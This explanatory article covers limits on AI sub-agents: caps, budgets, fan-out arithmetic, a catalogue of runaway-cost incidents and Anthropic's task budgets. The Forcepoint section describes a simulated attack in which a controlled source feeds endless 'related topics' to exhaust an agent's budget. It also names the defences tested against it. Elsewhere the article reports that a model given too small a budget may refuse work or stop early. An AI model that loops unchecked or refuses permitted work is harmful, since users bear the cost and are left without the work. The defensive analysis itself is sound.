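# Limits on Delegated Sub-Agents: Deadlines, Call Caps and Required Partial Reports

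## What a sub-agent is and what can be limited

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by calling tools. The tools search files, run commands or read web pages, and the model uses each result to choose the next step. Many agent products also let one agent, the parent, start another, called a sub-agent, to do part of its task. The parent waits for the sub-agent and uses its report. A sub-agent may start sub-agents of its own.

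Developers use delegation to run parts of a job in parallel and to keep bulky intermediate material away from the main agent. But delegation also increases the amount of work that nobody is watching, so developers limit how long sub-agents may run, how many calls they may make and how much they may spend. Some also require a sub-agent to return the work it has done so far when a limit stops it.

### The agent loop

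Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* describes agents as typically just language models using tools in a loop. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes this loop in the Agent SDK, a kit for building agents on top of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The software sends the model a prompt, standing instructions, a list of tools and the conversation so far. The model answers with text, requests for tool calls, or both. The software runs the tools, adds the results to the conversation and calls the model again. One such pass is a turn. The loop ends when the model answers without requesting a tool call, and the text of that answer is the result.

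In Anthropic's example, an agent asked to fix the failing tests in one file takes four turns. In the first turn it runs the tests and finds three failures, and in the second it reads the code and the test file. In the third it edits the code and runs the tests again, and in the fourth it reports that they pass. The third turn contains two tool calls, so the number of turns is not the same as the number of calls.

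The loop has no built-in limit. The Agent SDK has no default cap on turns or cost, and Anthropic warns that an open-ended prompt such as "improve this codebase" can run long.

### Delegation, and what the parent cannot see

An agent delegates by making a tool call that consists mainly of a written task. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the parent agent writes this task and the sub-agent normally starts with a fresh context (the text a model can see when it answers). The sub-agent receives its own instructions, the task and usually the project's instruction files, but not the parent's conversation or the files the parent has read. Its tool calls and their results stay inside the sub-agent, and only its final message goes back to the parent, according to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*. A sub-agent can therefore read dozens of files and add only one summary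 to the parent's context, which is much of the reason for using one.

Hermes, an agent made by Nous Research, works similarly. *Subagent Delegation* gives "Fix the error" as a bad task, because the sub-agent has no record of any error. A usable version includes the file, the line, the error message and the likely cause. The sub-agent's work therefore depends heavily on what the parent writes before it starts.

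Both products run delegated work in the background by default. The parent gets an immediate acknowledgement and receives the report in a later turn. Until then, the parent's context contains nothing about how the work is going, so it can't distinguish a sub-agent that is doing well from one that is repeating the same failed search, waiting on a command that will never return, or carefully investigating the wrong module. A sub-agent that investigates the wrong module may still end with a tidy summary.

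One exception is Hermes, which keeps a live transcript of each task and lets the parent list its running sub-agents, send them a correction or stop them. Nous Research still advises the parent to end its turn instead of polling transcripts while it waits. Reading everything would fill the parent's context with the material that delegation was meant to keep out.

Software outside the model can monitor sub-agents with fewer resources. Hermes tracks each sub-agent's model calls, tool activity and time of last activity, and interrupts one that shows no progress for 450 seconds between turns or 1,200 seconds inside a tool. This catches the hung command but not the repeated search or the work on the wrong module, because every new call counts as progress. Those cases require some cap on the amount of work.

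### What each limit covers and what it misses

The table lists the main limits, with defaults that Anthropic and Nous Research document for their products.

| Limit | Defaults | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Hermes: none on total running time | Everything the agent spends before time runs out |
| Turns or tool calls | Hermes: 250 turns per sub-agent; Agent SDK: none | The price and length of each turn, and the number of agents |
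| Tokens or money | Agent SDK: none | An agent that waits without calling the model |
| Sub-agents at once | Claude Code: 20; Hermes: 10 | The total over a session, since each agent that finishes frees a place |
| Sub-agents in total | Claude Code: none; Hermes: 2 in runs that answer one request and exit | How long each one runs and what it costs |
| Delegation depth (levels of sub-agents below the first agent) | Claude Code: 3; Hermes: 1 | The number of agents on each level |

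Time limits are the hardest to set well. A deadline is the moment by which delegated work must end, whereas a timeout applies to a single call. Earlier releases of Hermes stopped every sub-agent after a fixed time, first 300 seconds and later 600. Nous Research dropped this limit because it kept killing agents that were making steady progress, such as those on deep code reviews. Operators can still switch on a time cap, but it measures inactivity and restarts at every sign of progress. As a result, a sub-agent that keeps repeating the same steps can continue until it reaches its turn cap, and 250 turns at two minutes each take more than eight hours.

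A call cap (a maximum number of turns, model calls or tool calls) does not limit spending. Providers charge by the token, a fragment of text, and one call may send a few thousand tokens while another sends several hundred thousand. The price per token also depends on the model. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists input at $1 per million tokens for Claude Haiku 4.5 and $10 for Claude Fable 5.1.

A budget, meaning a maximum amount of tokens or money, has the opposite gap. A sub-agent waiting on a hung command uses no tokens, so it never reaches the limit. Some services also charge for running time, but this hardly closes the gap. Anthropic charges $0.08 per hour for a running session of its hosted Managed Agents, so a stuck session needs twelve and a half hours to use up a dollar.

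Limits on the number of agents also have gaps. Claude Code won't start another sub-agent while 20 are running, but Anthropic notes that it doesn't check this limit when resuming a finished one, so the running count can pass 20. No single limit in the table is enough for unattended work. A reasonable minimum is one limit on time, one on spending and one on the number or depth of agents.

### Advisory and enforced limits

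An advisory limit is stated to the model and works only if the model follows it. An enforced limit is one that software outside the model applies, whatever the model does.

Claude Code has both advisory and enforced limits. Claude Opus 5 delegates more readily than earlier models, so Claude Code's system prompt (the standing instructions) tells it not to start sub-agents unless asked. This limit is advisory because the tool for starting them stays available. Anthropic says that such an instruction "only steers Claude" and that developers should set the other limits as well. The depth limit is enforced. Claude Code normally withholds the tool from a sub-agent at the lowest permitted level, so that sub-agent has to do the work itself.

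An enforced limit and an instruction can occur in the same event. When a parent asks for a sub-agent beyond the permitted 20, Claude Code refuses and returns an error message with an instruction not to retry. The model can still retry, but Claude Code will refuse again, and each attempt uses tokens.

### What happens when an agent reaches a limit

The mildest outcome of reaching a limit is that the software refuses the next call and lets the run continue. Claude Code's limit on simultaneous sub-agents works this way. Agents already running are unaffected, and the parent receives the refusal as an ordinary tool result. It can then wait or do the work itself.

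The software can also cut off the run. When a main agent in the Agent SDK reaches its turn cap or budget, the developer gets an error code, the cost and a session number for resuming, but no result text, so Anthropic tells developers to check the type of result before reading it. When a sub-agent reaches its own turn cap, however, Claude Code returns its output labelled as partial, and the parent can resume the sub-agent. How useful the output is depends on when the sub-agent stopped. When someone stops a sub-agent in Hermes, the parent receives the sub-agent's last text, which may be a finding or only a remark about what it was going to try next.

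The remaining possibility is to give the agent a last turn in which to report. Hermes comes close to this when an operator has set an inactivity cap. After about 80% of the permitted idle time, the software sends the sub-agent a one-line warning to return its summary now. The sub-agent can ignore the warning, but the cut-off is enforced. The warning would help most when a sub-agent is stuck inside a tool call, but the sub-agent cannot act on it then because the message arrives only between turns.

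Developers who want a partial report (a structured account of what the agent did, found and left undone) need to reserve part of the agent's limit for writing it. Anthropic describes the SDK's turn cap as counting only turns with tool calls. In another version of the same explanation, however, Anthropic tells developers to allow one extra turn for the final text, because otherwise the run ends in an error with no final response. If the second version is right, a cap of three turns in the example of the failing tests would let the agent fix the code but stop it before it could report the fix.

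### Two sums

Fan-out is the growth in the number of agents or calls when one request starts many others. Suppose that each agent starts five sub-agents, that delegation goes three levels deep, as Claude Code allows by default, and that every agent may make 20 calls. Twenty is a realistic figure: Vercel's *Loop Control* gives it as the default number of steps after which agents stop in the company's AI SDK, another kit for building agents. The number of agents is

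1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156,

and together they may make 156 × 20 = 3,120 calls. No agent has broken its cap. The lowest level accounts for 125 of the agents and 2,500 of the calls, so taking away one level of depth leaves 31 agents and 620 calls.

Nous Research gives a similar warning about Hermes, where three sub-agents per agent and three levels can produce 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 agents on the lowest level. The levels above add 12 sub-agents, for a total of 39, and at the default limit of 250 turns each they can take up to 9,750 turns.

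A budget set separately for each agent multiplies in the same way, so one dollar per agent permits $156 in the first example. The spending limit in the Agent SDK avoids this because Anthropic counts the requests of all sub-agents towards one total. How closely spending stays within such a limit depends on when the software checks the total.

The other sum concerns a single agent. As exe.dev's *Expensively Quadratic* describes, a coding agent sends the whole conversation so far to the model on every pass through the loop. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, the first turn sends 2,000, the second 4,000 and the third 6,000. Over *n* turns the agent sends

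2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + *n*) = 2,000 · *n*(*n* + 1)/2

input tokens. That is 420,000 tokens for 20 turns and 10.1 million for 100. Five times as many turns send 24 times as many tokens, so raising a call cap "to be safe" can cost far more than the new number suggests.

With prompt caching, the provider keeps text it has already processed and charges less to read it again. Anthropic charges 0.1 times the normal input price for these reads on most Claude models, and less on some newer ones. Storing new text for five minutes costs 1.25 times the normal price. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, at $2 per million input tokens, the 100-turn run would cost $20.20 in input without caching, and about $2.48 if every turn stores its 2,000 new tokens and reads all the earlier ones from the cache. The 20-turn run would cost about $0.18 with the same caching, so the longer run is still about 14 times as expensive.

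Each cached read costs little, but the reads add up over a long run. exe.dev estimates that they probably dominate the cost of a conversation by the time it reaches 50,000 tokens. In *Watch out for cache read costs*, Alderson calculates that cache reads alone cost $16.31 in a 100-turn run on Claude Opus 5 with an average context of roughly 330,000 tokens.

When the context is nearly full, the Agent SDK replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary, so the growth does not continue forever. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost when this happens, which could include an advisory limit written into the first message.

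## Runaway work on record: 63 budget overruns and a simulated attack

Users who lose money to a runaway agent often report it on the software's public issue tracker. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) catalogued such reports from 21 open-source projects and counted 63 confirmed incidents between 2023 and early 2026. Most of the reported sums are small, and many reports give none. The threads are useful mainly because users and developers describe what the agent was doing when it overspent.

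### How 167 candidates became 63 incidents

Khan, an independent researcher, began with agent projects that had at least 1,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub, a rough measure of popularity. A project qualified if it offered an option for limiting cost or tokens, or if an issue title mentioned a cost overrun. Khan then searched the projects' issues for terms such as "runaway", "infinite loop" and "max_turns". The first round returned about 950 results, which a language model filtered before a person read them. A person did all the searching in the second round.

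The published survey lists 167 candidates, of which Khan kept 110. An entry needed a stated loss or inflated token count, a specific account of how the failure happened, or an acknowledgement of the problem by a maintainer (a developer who runs the project). The 57 rejected candidates include duplicates, general questions and ordinary rate-limit errors. One, titled "Cost getting too high", came from a user who had misunderstood how LangChain, a kit for building agents, retrieves documents.

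Of the 110, 63 count as confirmed incidents, meaning that an end user reported overspending with reproducible symptoms and Khan quotes the report. Another 28 are gaps that maintainers acknowledged, 14 are requests for a budget control with no incident attached, and 5 are borderline. The confirmed cases are less certain than that label suggests, because the evidence is the thread and not the user's invoice.

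### Eight groups of causes

Khan sorts all 110 entries, including those without an incident, into eight groups by the way the cost arose.

| Group | Entries | Projects | What happens, with an example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 | 12 | The agent repeats a failing step. One agent kept retrying a database query until it reached its recursion limit. |
| Poor cost visibility | 22 | 9 | The software shows a wrong cost or none. One counter showed 815 tokens for a request of about 13,000. |
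| Context growth | 13 | 7 | Each call sends more text than it should. One monitoring component sent up to 2 million tokens in a single call. |
| Storage growth | 13 | 5 | The software saves far too much. One user reported $100 of spending after 20 or 30 test conversations. |
| No budget control | 12 | 6 | The product has no overall spending limit, or has one that does not work. |
| Delegation fan-out | 11 | 6 | Several agents working on one request multiply the calls. |
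| Silently dropped options | 6 | 3 | The software ignores a setting, such as a maximum number of retries, without a warning. |
| Multimodal cost | 6 | 2 | An image enters the prompt as text. One image produced a prompt of 254,201 tokens. |

Retry loops are the largest group, but 40 of the 110 entries concern poor cost visibility, missing budget controls or dropped options. In these cases the agent may have worked normally while the meter, the limit or a setting failed. A wrong meter costs nothing by itself, but people take longer to notice the spending, and any limit that relies on the same count can be wrong too.

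Even a limit that works as designed may apply at the wrong time. Mastra, another kit for building agents, has a component that trims the conversation to a maximum number of tokens. One user set the maximum to 127,000 and found that the component ran only once, when the agent loaded its memory. Each tool result in the agent's loop then added text, and nothing trimmed the conversation again before the next call. The maintainer closed the issue as "by design for now".

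Maintainers sometimes have good reasons for not adding a limit. In an issue about growing context in smolagents, a small agent library, a maintainer said the team had decided against shortening the record of earlier steps because that "would introduce silent errors". An agent that loses part of a file without noticing may give a wrong answer instead of an expensive one. This objection applies to limits that remove text in the background, but much less to limits that stop the run and report the stop.

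### Five entries step by step

In October 2025 a user reported that Claude Code was repeating compaction, the step in which it summarises a nearly full conversation, in a loop because the context kept filling up again. Each summary required sending the long conversation to the model, so every round cost money without advancing the task. The user spent $235 in four days, or about $59 a day, which Khan extrapolates to roughly $1,760 a month.

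Anthropic's developers fixed this case within two days. But a similar report from August 2025 has at least ten related issues, and a bot closed it in January 2026 after 60 days without activity. Claude Code now has a safeguard for one form of the problem. According to Anthropic, if a file or tool output immediately refills the context several times in a row, the software stops compacting, shows a "thrashing" error and suggests reading the oversized file in smaller pieces. This enforced limit can take effect long before a general cap on turns or spending would.

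In 2024, a user of Danswer, an open-source assistant for searching company documents, warned others after spending 2,000 euros in a few days. This is the largest loss in the catalogue. Khan converts it to about $2,150 and files it under missing budget controls. It makes up most of the money in the catalogue, so an average loss per incident would mean little. The warning is less informative about agents than about how long the spending lasted, which was days without any limit ending it.

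In November 2024, a user of Aider, a coding agent, reported spending $83 in a single day. The trouble began when the model provider refused calls because the user had sent too many tokens in a short time, and Aider retried. Another user in the thread saw the same call grow from 114,000 tokens to 915,000 and paid $2.75 for one message. The maintainer thought the problem was mainly how Aider displayed the tokens, and a bot closed the issue in December without a fix. The cause remains disputed, although a display error alone would not easily explain the first user's $83.

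In February 2026 a user of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, reported a delegation fan-out in which one session made 123 calls to Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's more expensive models, in 16 minutes and cost $4.85. Each call cost less than four cents, so no single call looks suspicious, but at that pace the session would cost $18 an hour and about $145 over an eight-hour night. The session had no cap, and the developers declined to add one.

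A cap on each agent might not have helped, because several agents sharing the 123 calls could each have stayed below it.

The catalogue also lists an April 2026 issue about Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, under delegation fan-out, although the problem here was that the user could no longer delegate. Codex allows only a certain number of sub-agents at once, and those from earlier rounds of work had kept their slots. The reporter counted 24 sub-agents started and 14 closed over nine rounds, and Codex refused to start new ones from the fourth round onwards. A maintainer closed the issue as intended behaviour. Another user then opened an issue about orphaned sub-agents, which keep running when no parent is waiting for them.

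Unlike the OpenClaw session, the Codex session had an enforced limit on simultaneous agents. But such a limit depends on an accurate count of the agents still working, and a miscount can block a session completely.

### How far the catalogue can be trusted

Khan chose projects partly because they had such failures, then searched them for words that describe such failures. The catalogue can therefore show that overruns recur in independently developed software, but not how often they happen, and Khan makes no claim about that. The yearly counts (18 entries in 2023, 25 in 2024, 52 in 2025 and 15 up to April 2026) aren't evidence of a trend either, because the number of projects and users also grew. The catalogue includes no closed products such as Cursor.

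A second search slightly reduces the concern about selection. Khan took 20 projects ranked by stars, without requiring any sign of a budget problem, collected 3,461 issues and read 186 of them. Twelve of the 20 projects had at least one qualifying issue, so the original 21 projects were probably not unusually careless. However, only one person classified these issues, and only about 25 of the 63 that qualified (coincidentally also the main catalogue's total) were classified from the full thread.

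For the main catalogue, a second rater, who had not seen the first set of labels, classified the entries again. Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of entries on which they agree and *p*ₑ the share expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. On the type of entry the raters agreed in 101 of 113 cases, or 89.4%. Chance would give about 35%, so kappa is 0.837. (The sample has 113 cases because three entries appear twice after renumbering.) On the cause they agreed in only 58 of 110 cases, and kappa is 0.44. For delegation fan-out alone it is about 0.25.

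The low kappa of 0.44 is understandable, because a sub-agent that retries a failing call while its context grows belongs in three groups at once. But it means that "11 cases of delegation fan-out" is one person's reading of the threads, and another careful reader could easily count 8 or 15. The paper is also inconsistent, since one passage reports the kappa and a later one states that no second rater assessed the causes.

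The high figure doesn't quite support the number 63 either. The raters labelled 27 of the final 110 as bugs that the developers fixed, 55 as bugs they did not fix, 7 as behaviour that a maintainer presented as inherent or intended, and 21 as feature requests. The two bug categories total 82, not 63. Khan calls the division into 63, 28, 14 and 5 an editorial grouping and concedes that a reader cannot recover it by filtering the published labels. The raters also agreed least on the boundary between an unfixed bug and a feature request. The evidence supports no count more precise than "several dozen".

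The catalogue gives a fair picture of how developers respond. When they fixed a bug, they were often quick, and several patches came the same day or the next. But half of all entries are labelled as unfixed. Khan adds that nobody prevented any of the overruns before a user had paid for them. This is not very surprising, because people seldom file bug reports about overruns that were prevented.

### Larger claims from outside the catalogue

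Articles about the cost of agents often repeat an unverified story in which two agents answered each other for eleven days and ran up $47,000. Nothing in Khan's catalogue comes close to that sum, but this is only weak evidence against the story, since Khan searched issue trackers and not blogs or company accounts. On an issue tracker, developers can question the user who reported a fault and try to reproduce it. A retold anecdote offers no such check, so the $47,000 is not a reliable measure of what such loops cost.

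There is much better evidence for a smaller loss. In *AI makes mistakes, too*, Albergotti (2026), the technology editor of the news site Semafor, describes how Codex cost him just under $500. A software fault had erased his Codex conversations, so he reinstalled the program and asked it to revive an ambitious project. The agent reviewed the same data over and over on a computer at home while he travelled in Europe with a poor connection. Whenever his credit ran out, OpenAI charged him another $5, on some days more than 20 times.

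The bill amounts to almost 100 top-ups of $5 each. Albergotti had never set a limit on them, and OpenAI gave no refund. His account is first-hand and includes the amount, the product and his own mistakes. The cause is less certain, because the explanation that the agent took its prompt "too literally" came from Codex itself.

Even a crude limit on the account would have helped Albergotti. Microsoft argues that a monthly budget cap can't stop a runaway, because the provider tallies the month's spending only after the run has finished. An agent that spends quickly needs a limit that responds quickly, so this is right for a burst like OpenClaw's 16 minutes, but it is too strong for a loop that goes on for weeks. A $50 cap on monthly top-ups would have ended Albergotti's loop after ten charges.

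There is little evidence on how often such events happen beyond surveys by companies with something to sell. Cognizant (2026), a consulting and technology company, surveyed 250 managers responsible for technology spending in the United States, Britain and India between 27 August and 5 September. All were directors or higher at companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million. In November Cognizant reported that 97% of the organisations had had an agent session "escalate beyond expected cost or activity".

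That wording is broad enough to include a session that took 30 calls instead of an expected 20, and an organisation needs only one such session among thousands to be counted in the 97%. A more useful figure is the 36%, about 90 of the 250, that reported a runaway session with a material effect on budget or operations. Loop breakers, software that stops an agent that keeps repeating itself, were the least common safeguard in the survey, at 32%. Only 46% had defined, for most of their workflows, when a person steps in.

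Cognizant also reports that 72% of the organisations had gone over budget on AI, but concedes that this doesn't prove that runaway agents were the cause. The article ends by recommending a Cognizant product meant to make AI costs predictable. The survey is decent evidence that managers at large companies recognise the problem, but it is a poor basis for estimating how much money runaway agents waste.

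### Forcepoint's simulated attack

Nobody meant any harm in the cases above, but an attacker could provoke the same behaviour on purpose. In September 2026, the security company Forcepoint published a simulation of such an attack. SC Media reports that the target was a research assistant instructed to look into related topics. The simulated attacker controlled one of the assistant's sources, which returned further "related topics" each time the assistant consulted it, so the assistant always had more to investigate.

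Each lookup in the attack follows from the agent's own instructions and would look reasonable to someone who checked it on its own. The attack requires no break-in or forbidden command. An advisory limit such as "research only what is necessary" might not help much, because the source is designed to make every new topic look necessary.

Forcepoint ran two versions of the agent. The one without safeguards made 500 tool calls at a simulated cost of $10. The other had a call budget, a limit on recursion depth (how many levels of follow-up it could pursue) and a circuit breaker, software that ends the run when it detects excessive fan-out. It made one call, costing $0.02.

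The $10 figure comes from multiplying two numbers Forcepoint chose for the demonstration, a ceiling of 500 calls and a price of two cents per call. With a ceiling of 5,000, the same agent would have "cost" $100. The lookups were also simulated, and Forcepoint told SC Media that it had not yet seen a real case. The published results cover only calls and costs. An agent that stops after one call saves money but has done hardly any research, and a usable limit would have to let legitimate sources through.

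What the simulation does demonstrate is that the unprotected agent had no reason of its own to stop. Suppose that every lookup returns three new subtopics and the agent follows them all. After *d* levels of follow-up it has made

1 + 3 + 9 + … + 3^*d* = (3^(*d*+1) − 1)/2

calls. That is 364 calls after five levels and 1,093 after six, so the agent would pass Forcepoint's ceiling on the sixth level. After ten levels it would have made 88,573 calls, costing $1,771 at two cents each. A depth limit of two would hold it to 13 calls and 26 cents. Jyotika Singh, the Forcepoint researcher behind the simulation, makes the same point less formally when she warns that without the ceiling the cost could be orders of magnitude higher.

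The calculation assumes a constant price per call, which understates the total because a growing context makes later calls more expensive. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common security risks, gives an example in which the cost of a turn rises from $0.001 to about $0.50 by turn 100. If the rise is even, the whole session costs about $25, and a dozen such sessions cost about $300. According to OWASP, no single request there would trigger a rate limit.

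Forcepoint took its scenario from "unbounded consumption", an entry in OWASP's 2026 list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. The term refers to an application's lack of proper control over the resources it uses. The entry rose from tenth place in the 2025 list to sixth in 2026, which SC Media links to growing concern about exhausted budgets and more complex agent tools. Besides runaway agents, it covers attackers who use a stolen access key to run up somebody else's bill, prompts that make a model reason at great length about a simple question, and mass queries intended to copy a model. Because the entry is so broad, its new rank doesn't measure how common fan-out attacks are.

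Forcepoint recommends hard spending caps on each access key and circuit breakers that monitor the number of steps, depth and cost of each run. Singh considers ownership the harder problem, because security teams rarely look at bills and finance teams rarely look at how an agent works. His point would also apply to the accidental cases. At Danswer, someone with access to the bill could have noticed the 2,000 euros on the first day if it was their job to look.

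### Failures that no bill shows

An application that hangs uses no tokens while it waits, so a spending dashboard shows low costs rather than a failure. In August 2024 a LangChain user reported that an application stopped responding after it exceeded Anthropic's limit of 40,000 tokens per minute. The software raised no error and no timeout ended the wait, so the user had to restart the server. A bot closed the issue in December without a fix.

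A bill includes duplicated work but doesn't separate it from useful work. In *Agent enters infinite loop re-reading the exact same file range*, a user of the code editor Cursor reports that its agent read the same part of a file dozens or hundreds of times, until the user stopped it manually. In *Infinity request loop*, a user of Google's Antigravity, another coding tool, reports that it kept reading and processing the same files until it had used all the credits. This happened with both Gemini and Claude models, which gave the user some reason to suspect the surrounding software. Both are unconfirmed reports by single users. However, the pattern they describe would be easy to detect, because software can recognize repeated calls with identical arguments without understanding the task.

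The most frustrating loss is the findings themselves. In *GPT-5.6*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a Codex user reports a session on 29 July 2026 with 25,000 calls, 76 restarts and no results. The session used up the user's whole allowance for the period. Larger jobs with several sub-agents had finished normally earlier in the month. The user concluded from the local logs that the program was stuck in a cycle of restarting and compacting. The post doesn't give OpenAI's view, so this diagnosis is only the user's.

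Limits can cause the same loss. Khan quotes an issue in which developers using OpenAI's Agents SDK, a kit for building agents, asked how to end a run gracefully after it exceeded its maximum number of turns. A maintainer replied, "We don't have anything amazing here right now". An agent that reaches its cap after finding nine of ten answers may then return none of them.

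## Anthropic's limits: one the model is shown and one the platform enforces

Anthropic ran into several of these failures with Claude's Research feature, in which a lead agent plans the work, starts sub-agents that search in parallel and combines what they return. According to *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), early versions started 50 sub-agents for simple questions, searched endlessly for sources that did not exist, and carried on after they had enough results. The lead agent could not steer its sub-agents and waited for each group to finish, so one endless search could hold up the whole answer.

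### Rules written into the research prompts

Anthropic's main remedy was to change the prompts. Agents were poor at judging how much effort a question needed, so the developers gave the lead agent explicit rules. A simple factual question gets one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls. A direct comparison may need two to four sub-agents with 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research may need more than ten sub-agents with clearly divided responsibilities.

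Under these rules a simple question takes at most 10 calls and a comparison at most 60. Fifty sub-agents making only three calls each would make 150 in total. But the rules set no limit for the questions that need the most calls, because "more than ten" has no upper bound.

Anthropic reports that the rules help keep agents from putting too much effort into simple questions, but it gives no before-and-after figures. It also mentions guardrails to stop agents from "spiraling out of control" but doesn't describe them. This makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the rules.

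Anthropic had a reason to prefer flexible rules. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. A cap tight enough to stop every wasteful search would probably also stop some long searches that were about to succeed. However, the 80% figure is a correlation on deliberately hard questions, so it is weak evidence about what 50 sub-agents add to an easy one. Agents also use many more tokens than chats. According to Anthropic, a single agent typically uses about four times as many, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many.

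Anthropic has published example prompts from the system. The prompt for research sub-agents sets a limit of under 20 tool calls and about 100 sources, and includes a warning that the system will terminate a sub-agent that exceeds it. At around 15 calls, the sub-agent should stop searching and submit its report.

The gap between 15 and 20 calls is a report reserve, the part of a limit that an agent saves for writing its report. Submitting the report takes only one call, but the rest of the margin is useful because the prompt encourages parallel calls. An agent that has made 14 calls and sends three at once reaches 17. Sources have no such margin, since the prompt gives about 100 as both the stopping point and the limit.

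The prompt also contains smaller limits that conflict. A simple task should take under five calls, but the minimum is five. A very difficult task can take up to 15, but the recommended maximum is ten. The threat of termination is only text, so it is enforced only if software counts the calls and stops the sub-agent.

### Task budgets: a countdown for the model

When a limit is only written in the prompt, the model has to keep count itself. Task budgets, a beta feature Anthropic introduced in 2026, give it a running count. Anthropic's *Task budgets* explains that the developer sets a token total in the request, and Anthropic's servers insert a marker into the conversation showing how many tokens remain. The model is meant to use this countdown to set priorities and, near the end, to summarise its findings or report its progress instead of stopping mid-action.

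The budget covers all the thinking, tool calls, tool results and written text involved in responding to one user message, which may take many requests. It does not count the earlier conversation again each time the developer's program resends it.

In Anthropic's example, an agent with a budget of 100,000 tokens checks a code repository for security problems. It first uses 5,000 tokens on thinking and a tool call, which leaves 95,000. It then reads a 2,800-token result and generates another 4,000 tokens, leaving 88,200. Finally, it reads 1,200 tokens and writes a 6,000-token report, so the countdown ends at 81,000, with 19,000 tokens used.

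A task budget is a poor guide to the bill because resent text doesn't count toward it. The 100-turn run that adds 2,000 tokens per turn sends 10.1 million input tokens but would use only 200,000 tokens of a task budget. A ten-turn run that adds 20,000 tokens per turn would also use 200,000, but it sends only 1.1 million input tokens.

The smallest budget Anthropic accepts is 20,000 tokens, and a request with less returns an error, so a developer can't set a budget of 8,000 for a small sub-agent that needs only that many. Anthropic recommends running a sample of tasks without a budget and using the 99th percentile of their token use as the starting budget. About 99 in 100 ordinary tasks would fit within that budget, and the countdown would matter mainly for unusually long ones.

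A token budget that is too small can cause problems before the agent has used any of it. The June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Task budgets* warns that a model given 20,000 tokens for a coding job that takes several hours may refuse the job, drastically reduce its scope, or stop early with a partial result. If an agent starts refusing work after a developer sets a budget, Anthropic advises raising the budget before changing anything else.

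When Anthropic's servers summarise a full conversation during a task, the countdown continues. If the developer's own program summarises it, the servers have no record of the tokens the agent used earlier, and the countdown goes back to the full total unless the program sends the remaining amount. If the program subtracts past use from the total but also resends the full history, the same tokens count twice, and Anthropic warns that the model will finish too early.

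A follow-up message such as "Continue." starts a new budget, so a program that sends one automatically whenever the agent stops would keep extending the limit. For now, the countdown includes earlier history still in the context, so the new budget starts below its full amount.

Anthropic calls task budgets "a soft hint, not a hard cap". A model may exceed its budget when interrupting an action would be more disruptive than finishing it. This is sensible when an agent is halfway through related file edits, since stopping there could leave the code broken. But Anthropic says only that overruns happen "occasionally", so experiments are needed to show how well models keep to a budget.

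API responses do not include the remaining budget, according to Anthropic, and a model that stops because its budget is low just ends its answer. The answer can look complete unless the text mentions unfinished work.

Task budgets can still be useful for demanding work. Li (2026), in *Reproduce Claude's agentic search benchmark scores in the Messages API*, combines them with automatic summarising to reproduce Anthropic's published results on two search benchmarks. Agents in such tests can make more than 30 tool calls and process hundreds of thousands of tokens, so they need to plan their remaining work.

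### What max_tokens cuts off

A task budget is used alongside an enforced limit, max_tokens, which caps how many tokens the model may generate in one response. When a response reaches that limit, the server cuts it off and gives max_tokens as the stop reason. If that response was the final report, the caller may receive only its beginning.

Anthropic's sample code sets a task budget of 64,000 tokens and max_tokens of 128,000. The budget covers the whole task, while max_tokens applies to each request. A single response could therefore use twice the task budget before the server cut it off, and ten responses could reach 1.28 million tokens.

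Anthropic recommends combining the two settings for a hard cap on cost or latency. This advice is incomplete, because an agent can keep making requests that each stay below max_tokens. Neither setting enforces a limit on the whole loop, so the developer's program also has to count the requests or their cost and stop sending them at a set limit. That isn't difficult when the program runs the loop itself.

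### The spending cap in Managed Agents

In Managed Agents, where Anthropic runs the loop, the platform enforces a spending cap for a whole session. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) demonstrates the cap with an agent that researches a software market and writes a brief for a product team. The agent's instructions tell it to keep researching until it is confident that the brief is complete, with no limit on the number of sources. Avilla deliberately set the cap at ten cents.

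The agent made 11 tool calls, most of them web searches. The session paused after 13.7 seconds of activity, with a recorded cost of 12 cents and the stop reason `budget_reached`. The agent had not yet written a message or any part of the brief.

The cost passed the cap because the platform checks it between model requests and lets the request that exceeds the cap finish. The two-cent overrun here is trivial, but overruns grow with the size of the request. One request with 500,000 uncached input tokens costs $5 on Claude Fable 5.1, before any output. The overrun could be larger if several sub-agents have requests in progress when the cost passes the cap, although Avilla mentions only a margin of one request.

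The platform calculates the cost from Anthropic's public token prices, regardless of any discount the customer has. A customer with a 20% discount and a $10 cap would reach the cap after about $8 of actual token charges. The cap covers only model tokens, so the hourly charge for a running session is extra.

The stop reason budget_reached means the cap ended the run. An agent that finishes normally produces end_turn instead, so a program can tell the two apart without reading the agent's text. But to find out how much of the task is done, the caller has to check the event log and any files the agent saved.

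The paused session keeps its files, tool state and conversation. When Avilla raised the cap to $5, the agent resumed the interrupted work without a new message and finished the brief for a total of $1.83. The original cap had covered less than 7% of that. Raising the cap by only a few cents would probably have paid for more searches and no summary, because the agent resumes the work it was doing.

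A developer can attach the cap only when creating the session and cannot restore it after removing it. Avilla recommends it for sessions that run unattended, including those where the amount of fan-out depends on the data. The platform can notify another program when a session reaches its cap, and that program can then raise the cap or leave it in place. If the program always raises it, the cap does little more than trigger notifications.

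### Turn caps for Claude Code's sub-agents

Claude Code lets a developer cap an individual sub-agent's turns with maxTurns, an optional setting in the file that defines the sub-agent. Anthropic notes that Claude Code ignores settings it doesn't recognise without reporting an error, so a developer who writes "max_turns" gets a sub-agent that starts normally but has no turn cap. Newer versions list unrecognised names in a debug log, but only if the developer turns that log on. Khan's catalogue includes similar cases.

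Anthropic explains that the partial label on a capped sub-agent's output marks the run as unfinished for the parent. The output still isn't a report, and Anthropic doesn't describe an extra turn for writing one. But a resumed sub-agent keeps its full history of calls, results and reasoning, so the parent could get a partial report afterward by asking it to summarize its findings instead of doing more work.

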